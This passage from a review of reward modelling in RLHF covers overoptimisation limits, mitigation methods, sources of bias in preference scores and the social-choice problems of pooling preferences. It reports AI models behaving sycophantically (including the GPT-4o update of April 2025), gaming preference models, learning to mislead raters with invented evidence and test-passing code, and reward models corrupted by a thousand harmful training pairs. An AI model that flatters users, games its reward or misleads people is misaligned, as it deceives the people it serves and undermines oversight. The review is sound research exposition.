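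*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had already reported that, in Anthropic's own training runs, the preference model's score rises roughly linearly with d, the square root of KL divergence, for much of training. The team's explanation is that doubling a small change in the policy's probabilities doubles the gain in average score but quadruples the KL divergence, so the gain is proportional to d.

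Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace this approximation with an exact formula. For the best possible policy under a KL penalty with weight β, the gain in the score it optimises is:

gain = β × (KL(π, π₀) + KL(π₀, π))

The two divergences average over answers from different policies. In the three-answer example from the discussion of training, with β at 1, they are 0.32 and 0.33. Their sum, 0.65, equals the rise in average score from 0.70 to 1.35.

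The Apple researchers overstate the disagreement when they say their result disproves the square-root rule. When scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their formula gives a gain of exactly σ√(2 × KL). For other distributions with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the square root is an upper limit on the gain.

Their experiments also compare real methods with the limit. On a safety task, the best possible gain in score within the range of distances they tested was 2.76. Best-of-n sampling reached 2.72, while the best training runs with GRPO and PPO reached 2.12 and 2.08. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. It also reached a higher KL divergence before it overoptimised, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. When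 they plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning had the higher peak.

### What more comparisons buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the formula for data that was missing in 2022. They ask how much true quality any method could gain from M comparisons without moving the policy further than a KL budget of K. In their model, the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all the possible answers suits any given prompt. The gain can't exceed:

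σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the data, sets the limit.

The proof bounds the gain once for K and once for M. For K, it uses the fact that the average of any quantity f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. The proof sets f to t times the amount by which an answer's quality exceeds the mean, for any positive t. The old policy selects answers independently of their quality, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

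The argument for M is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. So no policy can do better than one that knows the exact quality of every compared answer and picks the best one that suits the prompt. On average, about 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

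A policy can come within a factor of √2 of this limit when M and K are large. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers takes no more than M comparisons and reveals their full ranking, and the policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable answer. Aouad and colleagues prove that the same growth rate holds when the labels contain the random disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter preference model as the gold reward and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A small Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena users, and the gold model judged 300 pairs for each prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached.

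For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so the returns from extra data clearly diminish fast. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because ln M explained 99.0% and fit slightly better when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M.

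If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the data from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 11%, and increasing it again to 3 million adds another 9%. Doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. The fitted curves also contain a constant, so the percentages in a real project would differ. Each tenfold increase in data also justifies raising the KL budget by about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n sampling means drawing about ten times as many answers.

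These figures are for adding comparisons of the same quality, whereas Skywork improved its preference models mainly by correcting the comparisons it already had. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policy. They used best-of-n sampling and imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting answers they had already sampled. They also used the gold reward, which developers don't have, to choose the best n.

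### Errors that don't change the loss

Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that even unlimited comparisons may leave large errors in a preference model if those comparisons never connect certain kinds of answer. Their argument concerns the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the score gap between the two answers in each pair that people compared.

Suppose labellers compare refusals with other refusals and full answers with other full answers, but never a refusal with a full answer. For a certain prompt, the correct score for a full answer is 1 point higher than for a refusal. A preference model could add 2 points to every refusal without changing the score difference within any training pair, so its loss would stay the same. If the starting policy refuses half the time and β is 0.5, the best policy for the correct scores would refuse 12% of the time, and the best policy for the shifted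 scores would refuse 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, the best policy for the shifted scores would almost always refuse.

Such gaps in the data can arise easily. Monteiro Paes and colleagues mention projects that collect helpful and harmless answers separately, and projects that compare answers written with a search tool only with each other. In practice, the offset between the groups' scores won't be arbitrary, because a single network scores both groups and applies what it learned from one to the other, but the data contain no comparisons to check the offset against.

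They go too far in concluding that the Bradley-Terry loss captures only which answer is better, and that developers therefore need to record how strong each preference is. If people disagree, and comparisons connect all the kinds of answer, the share who prefer each one determines the size of the gap between scores. The claim holds when the labels for a pair always agree, as the gold model's labels did in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, because widening the gap then always lowers the loss. Recording the strength of preferences has also had mixed results so far. Meta's margins helped Llama 2's preference models, but the benefit shrank as the data grew.

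### Penalties and early stopping

The usual defence is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy reached. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping earlier would have done. At any given divergence, penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold reward. The team therefore used no penalty in its other experiments, though it warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

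Anthropic's KL penalty had little effect on the score. Bai, Jones and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points. They suspected it was unnecessary.

Neither a penalty nor early stopping helps much unless developers know where the peak is. The Anthropic team looked for it by splitting its comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. It then trained policies with one preference model and monitored them with the other. The two gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger preference models could be optimised against further before the scores diverged. The check can miss errors that both models share. When crowdworkers compared policies from different stages of training, the improvement also didn't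 match the preference models' predictions.

The right stopping point can also differ between kinds of prompt. Some of Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores could still rise. The team concluded that it had optimised too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

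### New comparisons where the proxy fails

Developers can correct the preference model as the policy changes, instead of stopping training early. Anthropic did this by retraining its preference models on new comparisons roughly every week. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so the team collected answers from several versions of the policy at once.

To check that the benefit didn't come only from more data, the team trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons of early answers. It trained another with the same number, split equally between early answers, answers chosen by best-of-n sampling and answers from newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. As policies improve, though, choices between their answers become harder to predict. The final preference model predicted 74% of choices between early answers but only 67% of choices between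 answers from the newer policies.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of such rounds. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a new preference model for each, the gain increases by b × d × ln k. Taken literally, the formula implies that four rounds could bring four times the best gain of a single round. That can't continue indefinitely, and the formula assumes that every new preference model is as good for its policy as the first was for the starting policy. Fresh comparisons also don't reduce the ordinary noise that lowers a, and people have to keep making them.

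*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes REFORM, a method for finding a preference model's errors before a policy exploits them. REFORM generates answers that the preference model scores wrongly and adds them to that model's training data. To find good answers with low scores, it takes likely next words from a policy that normally writes good answers and favours those that lower the score. It also favours more probable words, because minimising the score alone can produce nonsense. To find bad answers with high scores, it starts from a policy trained to behave badly and favours words that raise the score.

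REFORM labels these answers good or bad according to which policy wrote them. This is a weakness because a search for low scores may lead even a good policy to write a bad answer, and training on that answer as a good one would teach the preference model a new error. The method also corrects only the kinds of failure that its two policies can produce.

### Averaging several preference models

Another approach is to train several preference models and average their scores. An answer that exploits an error in one model gains less if the others don't share that error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using a proxy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, provided their errors average to zero.

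Averaging five preference models reduces the typical error by 55% if their errors are independent. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 23%, and adding more models could never raise it above 29%. Preference models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, especially those that come from the labellers.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite two earlier experimental studies of ensembles. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of building ensembles and concluded that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

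In a later comparison, averaging preference models had only a small benefit for accuracy. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, averaged three models that differed only in their random starting points. Across two base models and two amounts of data, RewardBench accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +2.1 points. An ensemble of three also takes about three times as much computation to train and run as a single model.

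### A Bayesian preference model

Duan and colleagues propose a single model that represents its own uncertainty. An ordinary preference model reduces an answer to a list of numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. Their version replaces both the numbers and the weights with probability distributions over non-negative values. Training penalises distributions that stray from simple defaults favouring values near zero. This is meant to make each score depend on a few strong features rather than on weak patterns that happened to fit the training data. The method adds negligible computation.

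In the same four comparisons, this model was 2 to 8 points more accurate on RewardBench than an ordinary preference model. It also relied much less on length. On a set of difficult pairs, the correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

To test for overoptimisation, the team used best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a KL divergence of about 5 nats. With one of the two base models, the ordinary preference model scored its chosen answers higher than the other two proxies scored theirs, but the gold model scored those answers lowest. The gold reward for the Bayesian model's choices kept rising. The gold model and the proxies were all trained on the same public dataset, so the test would miss errors that came from the data. It also stopped well short of the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached.

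The team also trained Llama 3.1 8B with the Bayesian model and PPO. GPT-4.1 judged the new policy better on 50% of difficult prompts and the original Llama better on 22%, with ties on the rest. Two human experts then judged 50 pairs of answers. One preferred the new policy by 52% to 42% and the other by 50% to 20%. Fifty pairs are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and a comparison with the original Llama can't show how much an ordinary preference model would have achieved.

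## Human and model biases that enter the scores

Overoptimisation does the most harm when a preference model makes the same kind of error on many prompts, because training can then exploit that error across all of them. Some of these errors come from people, because a preference model learns to predict their mistakes as well as their good judgements. Others are shortcuts, such as rewarding length, that happened to work on the training data. A preference model can also inherit biases from the language model it was built on, and a small amount of bad data can introduce harmful ones.

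### Flattery in human choices

Researchers call a language model sycophantic when it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

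All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' comparisons. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, although people also favoured truthful answers.

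Well-written flattery is harder to resist. The team collected 266 common misconceptions and used best-of-4,096 sampling to find a persuasive answer agreeing with each one. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the flattery, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattery still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions, so the wrong answers must have persuaded rather than flattered them.

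Optimising against this preference model with best-of-32 sampling made the policy less likely to repeat users' mistakes, while doing so with reinforcement learning made it more likely to. In another test, the team added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the preference model scored, and the model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. It could evidently distinguish sycophantic answers from others, but its ordinary scores didn't penalise sycophancy enough.

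### How much of the flattery comes from preferences

Users are often right, so an answer that agrees with them is often right too. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, across three datasets of human comparisons. The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

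| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People have a weak overall preference for agreeable answers. When one of two answers in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time, and much of that preference was for agreement with valid claims. However, Arena's voters, who were judging answers to their own questions, strongly favoured agreement on moral and interpersonal questions where the user was wrong. Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values, slightly favoured disagreement in such cases.

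Even appropriate preferences can mislead a preference model. If most claims in the training data are valid, the model may learn to score agreement highly, including agreement with false claims.

LLM judges can also introduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the same model trained with rubrics that suppressed those values. The team had searched for values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

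In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after every stage of training to find out when sycophancy appears. They used one benchmark each for giving up correct answers under pressure, echoing users' opinions and flattering people who ask for advice. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. For example, the models echoed users' opinions about 72% of the time after pretraining and 80% to 92% after learning to imitate example answers. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons (by 4.2 points on average), lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began.

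But the developers of the three open models used DPO or a related method at this stage, not reinforcement learning against a preference model. These methods generate no new answers, so the policy has less opportunity to learn what a preference model overrates. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found a sharp rise after DPO in one Olmo 3 model, so the result may also depend on the test and the exact model.

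### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

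OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published within days, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

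A reward signal can lose influence without becoming less accurate. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while user ratings score it 2 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. OpenAI gives no weights in either post, and calls its explanation an early assessment.

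OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". Users' approval was both a training signal and a test of the result, so the test was likely to miss flattery that the training had rewarded.

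After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release even if users liked the new version. OpenAI also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. In its earlier post, OpenAI had said it would revise how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

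### Wrong answers that persuade

People can also reward a wrong answer because they miss the error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such errors harder to spot. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and programming students had ten minutes to test it.

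The team trained the reading model with each of two preference models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming model's reward came from the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
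|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the models' work more often after training, although its correctness barely improved. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the students' own tests.

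However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that its bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. The reading model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, which left out the information needed to answer about 87% of the questions. The preference models received none of the story, so they could reward persuasive arguments but couldn't check them. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena votes, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

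Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story and switched to a newer Llama model that could process it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% after the original training. Accuracy stayed close to chance when they used the newer model with the old shortened stories, so the improvement depended on the full text. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

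The original results are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but they show what can happen when the scorer has no access to the facts. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and add that misleading behaviour has already occurred in production systems optimised for users' feedback. They distinguish this from the annotators' feedback used in standard RLHF.

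### How much of the gain is length

Longer answers are often more informative, so a preference model can predict many human choices from length alone. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this shortcut contributes to training. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model deliberately wrote better and worse replies.

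The team grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared the average score in each group before and after training. An increase within a group can't come from longer answers, and the rest of the overall increase comes from answers moving into higher-scoring groups. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so length accounted for 98% of the gain.

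Singhal and colleagues then replaced the preference model with a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. Simulated raters from AlpacaFarm compared the resulting model's answers with the starting model's.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Gain in score not due to length | Win rate, preference model | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
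| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |

By this measure, a preference model trained on thousands of comparisons was thus no better for training than a rule about length. The simulated raters may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model gave a win rate of only 48%, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the policy trained with the length reward. The team suspects that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add detail to make its answers longer. Without the penalty, the length reward's win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

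Stack may look better partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

### Lists, jargon and vague claims

Other shortcuts concern an answer's style. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), identifies formatting and an authoritative tone as features that reliably won approval during training and that a policy can then exaggerate.

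In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features separately. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The team compared the majority's choices with those of three LLM judges and four preference models trained on Skywork data.

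Averaged over the features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the preference models conflicted with the majority more than half the time. They conflicted least on lists, in about 15% of cases, because people like lists too. On flattery, the preference models favoured the altered answer about as often as people did, who chose it about 50% of the time, while the LLM judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

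The training data is part of the cause. In a Skywork sample, when only one of two answers used a structured format such as a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference model that learned only this tendency would add 0.64 to the score of every structured answer. If two answers were otherwise equal, this small bonus would make the structured one win every time. In the tests, structured answers won 89.5% of the time.

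### What debiasing achieves

Balancing the training data by length can reduce length bias, but it can also remove useful information. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. The correlation between length and score went from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Data augmentation worked better, cutting the correlation to 0.35 and raising accuracy slightly to 62.5%. Changes to reinforcement learning, such as a stronger KL penalty or a length penalty, usually produced shorter answers than ordinary PPO. They also lowered the preference model's score, and in some cases the policy stopped improving.

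Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their preference models further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labelled as worse. The share of the models' choices that conflicted with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and the models kept their overall performance on RewardBench.

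This method needs a list of known biases, and features may also matter in combination. Oprea and Bâra found that length, toxicity and the other explicit features they studied had weak effects separately but influenced preferences through their interactions. Duan and colleagues' Bayesian preference model also relied less on length, and it doesn't require developers to name each bias in advance.

### Values inherited from the starting model

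Two preference models trained on identical comparisons can still reward different values. In earlier work, an overlapping team scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A preference model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one that the same developer built on Meta's Llama with the same data scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

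Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found the same pattern across ten leading preference models and 54 versions of the question. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever.

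The difference was already present in the pretrained language models. To measure it, the team used DPO's method of deriving scores from two models' probabilities. They calculated the scores that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, giving more weight to tokens that either model was likely to use. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models.

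Training on preference data reduces this difference slowly. When the team trained Llama-based and Gemma-based preference models on the same 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely overcome the difference. A Qwen-based model leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. One likely reason is that ordinary comparisons seldom depend on whether someone values freedom above love, so the loss does little to correct the starting model's leaning.

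One-word answers are a narrow test, and Christian and colleagues don't measure how far these leanings carry over into longer answers from a trained policy. But the finding suggests a drawback to *RewardBench 2*'s advice to build the preference model from the same language model as the policy. A preference model built this way may share the policy's inherited values, and is then unlikely to correct them.

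### A thousand harmful pairs

The last source of error is a small amount of bad data. Training a language model on harmful examples in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) showed that the same thing happens to preference models.

Researchers further trained two of Skywork's 2025 preference models, each with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions. The two answers in each pair were similar in length and hedging, but the one labelled as preferred gave harmful advice. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs covering eight subjects, from law to home safety. They also trained the underlying language models on the same 1,000 pairs. A language model counted as preferring the harmful answer if it gave that answer a higher probability,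 adjusted for length.

| Share of pairs in which the model preferred harm | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| After imitating the harmful answers | 54.2% | 46.3% |
| After DPO on the pairs | 66.8% | 30.0% |
| Preference model before training | 0% | 0% |
| After training on the pairs | 87.6% | 91.5% |

Training on financial advice had an even stronger effect. Both preference models then scored the harmful answer higher in more than 95% of pairs. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On these, the Llama-based preference model scored the harmful answer higher 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training.

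The comparison with language models is less direct than it looks in the table. The probability of a text depends on its wording as well as its content, which may be why the untrained language models already gave the harmful text a higher probability in almost a quarter of pairs. A preference model's only task is to rank answers, and 1,000 reversed rankings directly train it to do that task wrongly. The final training also used only harmful pairs, and mixing the same number into millions of sound comparisons might do far less damage.

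A developer who downloaded one of these altered preference models could easily miss the problem. The Llama-based model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training, but this was still above the unaltered Qwen-based model's 77.9. Its safety score fell further, from 96.3 to 85.3, but even that drop does little to show that the model prefers harmful advice in most cases.

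To separate the effect of harmful content from that of narrow training, Puri and Prakash trained another copy of the Llama-based model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was preferred. Before this training, sound advice outscored harmful advice by an average of 37 points. Training on politeness cut this lead to 3 points, and the model then preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs. Only the harmful training made harmful advice outscore sound advice, but both kinds of training made the model's internal representations of the two much more alike.

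## Whose preferences the score represents

Even without these biases, a preference model gives each answer one score, although people disagree about which answers are better. Developers pool comparisons from many people, usually without telling the model who made each one. The score therefore combines these people's preferences by a rule that few developers consciously choose.

### What one score does to disagreement

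Suppose that 60% of raters mildly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher than B's. This gap would be the same however strongly the minority preferred B. If A is worth one unit more than B to each majority rater and five units less to each minority rater, B is better by an average of 1.4 units, but A still gets the higher score.

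Training then increases the majority's lead. With β at 0.1, a policy that initially gave each answer half the time would end up giving A 98% of the time.

The score reflects some of the strength of people's preferences if they choose inconsistently. Suppose 60% of people mildly prefer A and pick it only 55% of the time, while the other 40% strongly prefer B and pick it 90% of the time. A then wins 37% of comparisons, and B gets the higher score. But nobody can pick B more than 100% of the time, so beyond a certain point stronger preferences barely change the score. If the majority picked A 90% of the time, A would win at least 54% of comparisons however much the others disliked it.

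In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say the fitted score describes a "mythical user". They assume that each real person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and ask how far average utility, or value to users, can fall below the best achievable. If people with the strongest possible preference choose their favourite 99.3% of the time, and each person supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility. This figure is for the worst possible population, so it doesn't show how much real users lose.

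### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that scores fitted to pooled preferences rank answers by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. They assume unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a preference model flexible enough to fit any scores.

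Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to either alternative. B's fitted score is 0.31 higher than A's, which predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Without C in the data, A would come first, so the winner can depend on which other answers developers include. B may still be a reasonable choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% of people rank A last.

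Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, the counts would become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A, their favourite, would win. Paid labellers have little to gain from this, but organised users of a public chatbot might benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm of pooling preferences with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their comparisons teach the assistant to mention the grant less often, which spares them a small annoyance but could seriously harm poorer students. If people always pick their favourite, even unlimited comparisons can't in general identify the answer with the highest average utility. The problem largely disappears when opinions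 vary randomly and to the same extent for every answer, because the score then ranks answers correctly by average utility. Pooling is most harmful when a small group has much more at stake than everyone else.

### When no single scale fits

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example of a Condorcet cycle, in which majority preferences run in a circle. A third of people rank three answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A.

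Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-thirds majority requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, then A must score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. No set of scores can do this, because the three gaps must add up to zero and these add up to 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair.

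Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, scores can agree with every majority exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycles. They also prove that if people's rankings are drawn at random from a certain family of distributions, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. With three answers, about 6% of the populations in their simulation had a cycle. The last two results rest on assumptions about how opinions vary, not on people's ratings of chatbot answers. A cycle may do little harm, for example if it involves only mediocre answers and most people prefer some other answer to all of them.

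The formula can also fail without a cycle. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that a type of model that fits every individual may not fit the population. Suppose half of people are indifferent between A, B and C, while for the other half A scores 2 points higher than B and B scores 2 points higher than C. Overall, 69% choose A over B and 69% choose B over C. The formula then predicts that 83% will choose A over C, but only 74% do.

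A preference model that can distinguish more answers may encounter more cycles. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out that a model must give two answers the same score if it can't tell them apart. If it can, it has another comparison to fit, which may be part of a cycle. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But a model can always give the same score to answers it can tell apart, so more detail can't worsen the best possible fit. The extra error at higher levels of detail must come from how the scores were restricted or fitted.

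Nash learning from human feedback does not score answers on a single scale. It trains a model to predict how often people prefer one answer to another, then looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the three-way cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method has essentially the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility. However, if a majority prefers one answer to all others and no KL penalty applies, the method always gives that answer. Like ordinary RLHF, it would completely ignore the 40% who strongly prefer B.

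### Assumptions borrowed from utility theory

The idea that one number can represent a person's preferences rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It requires four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
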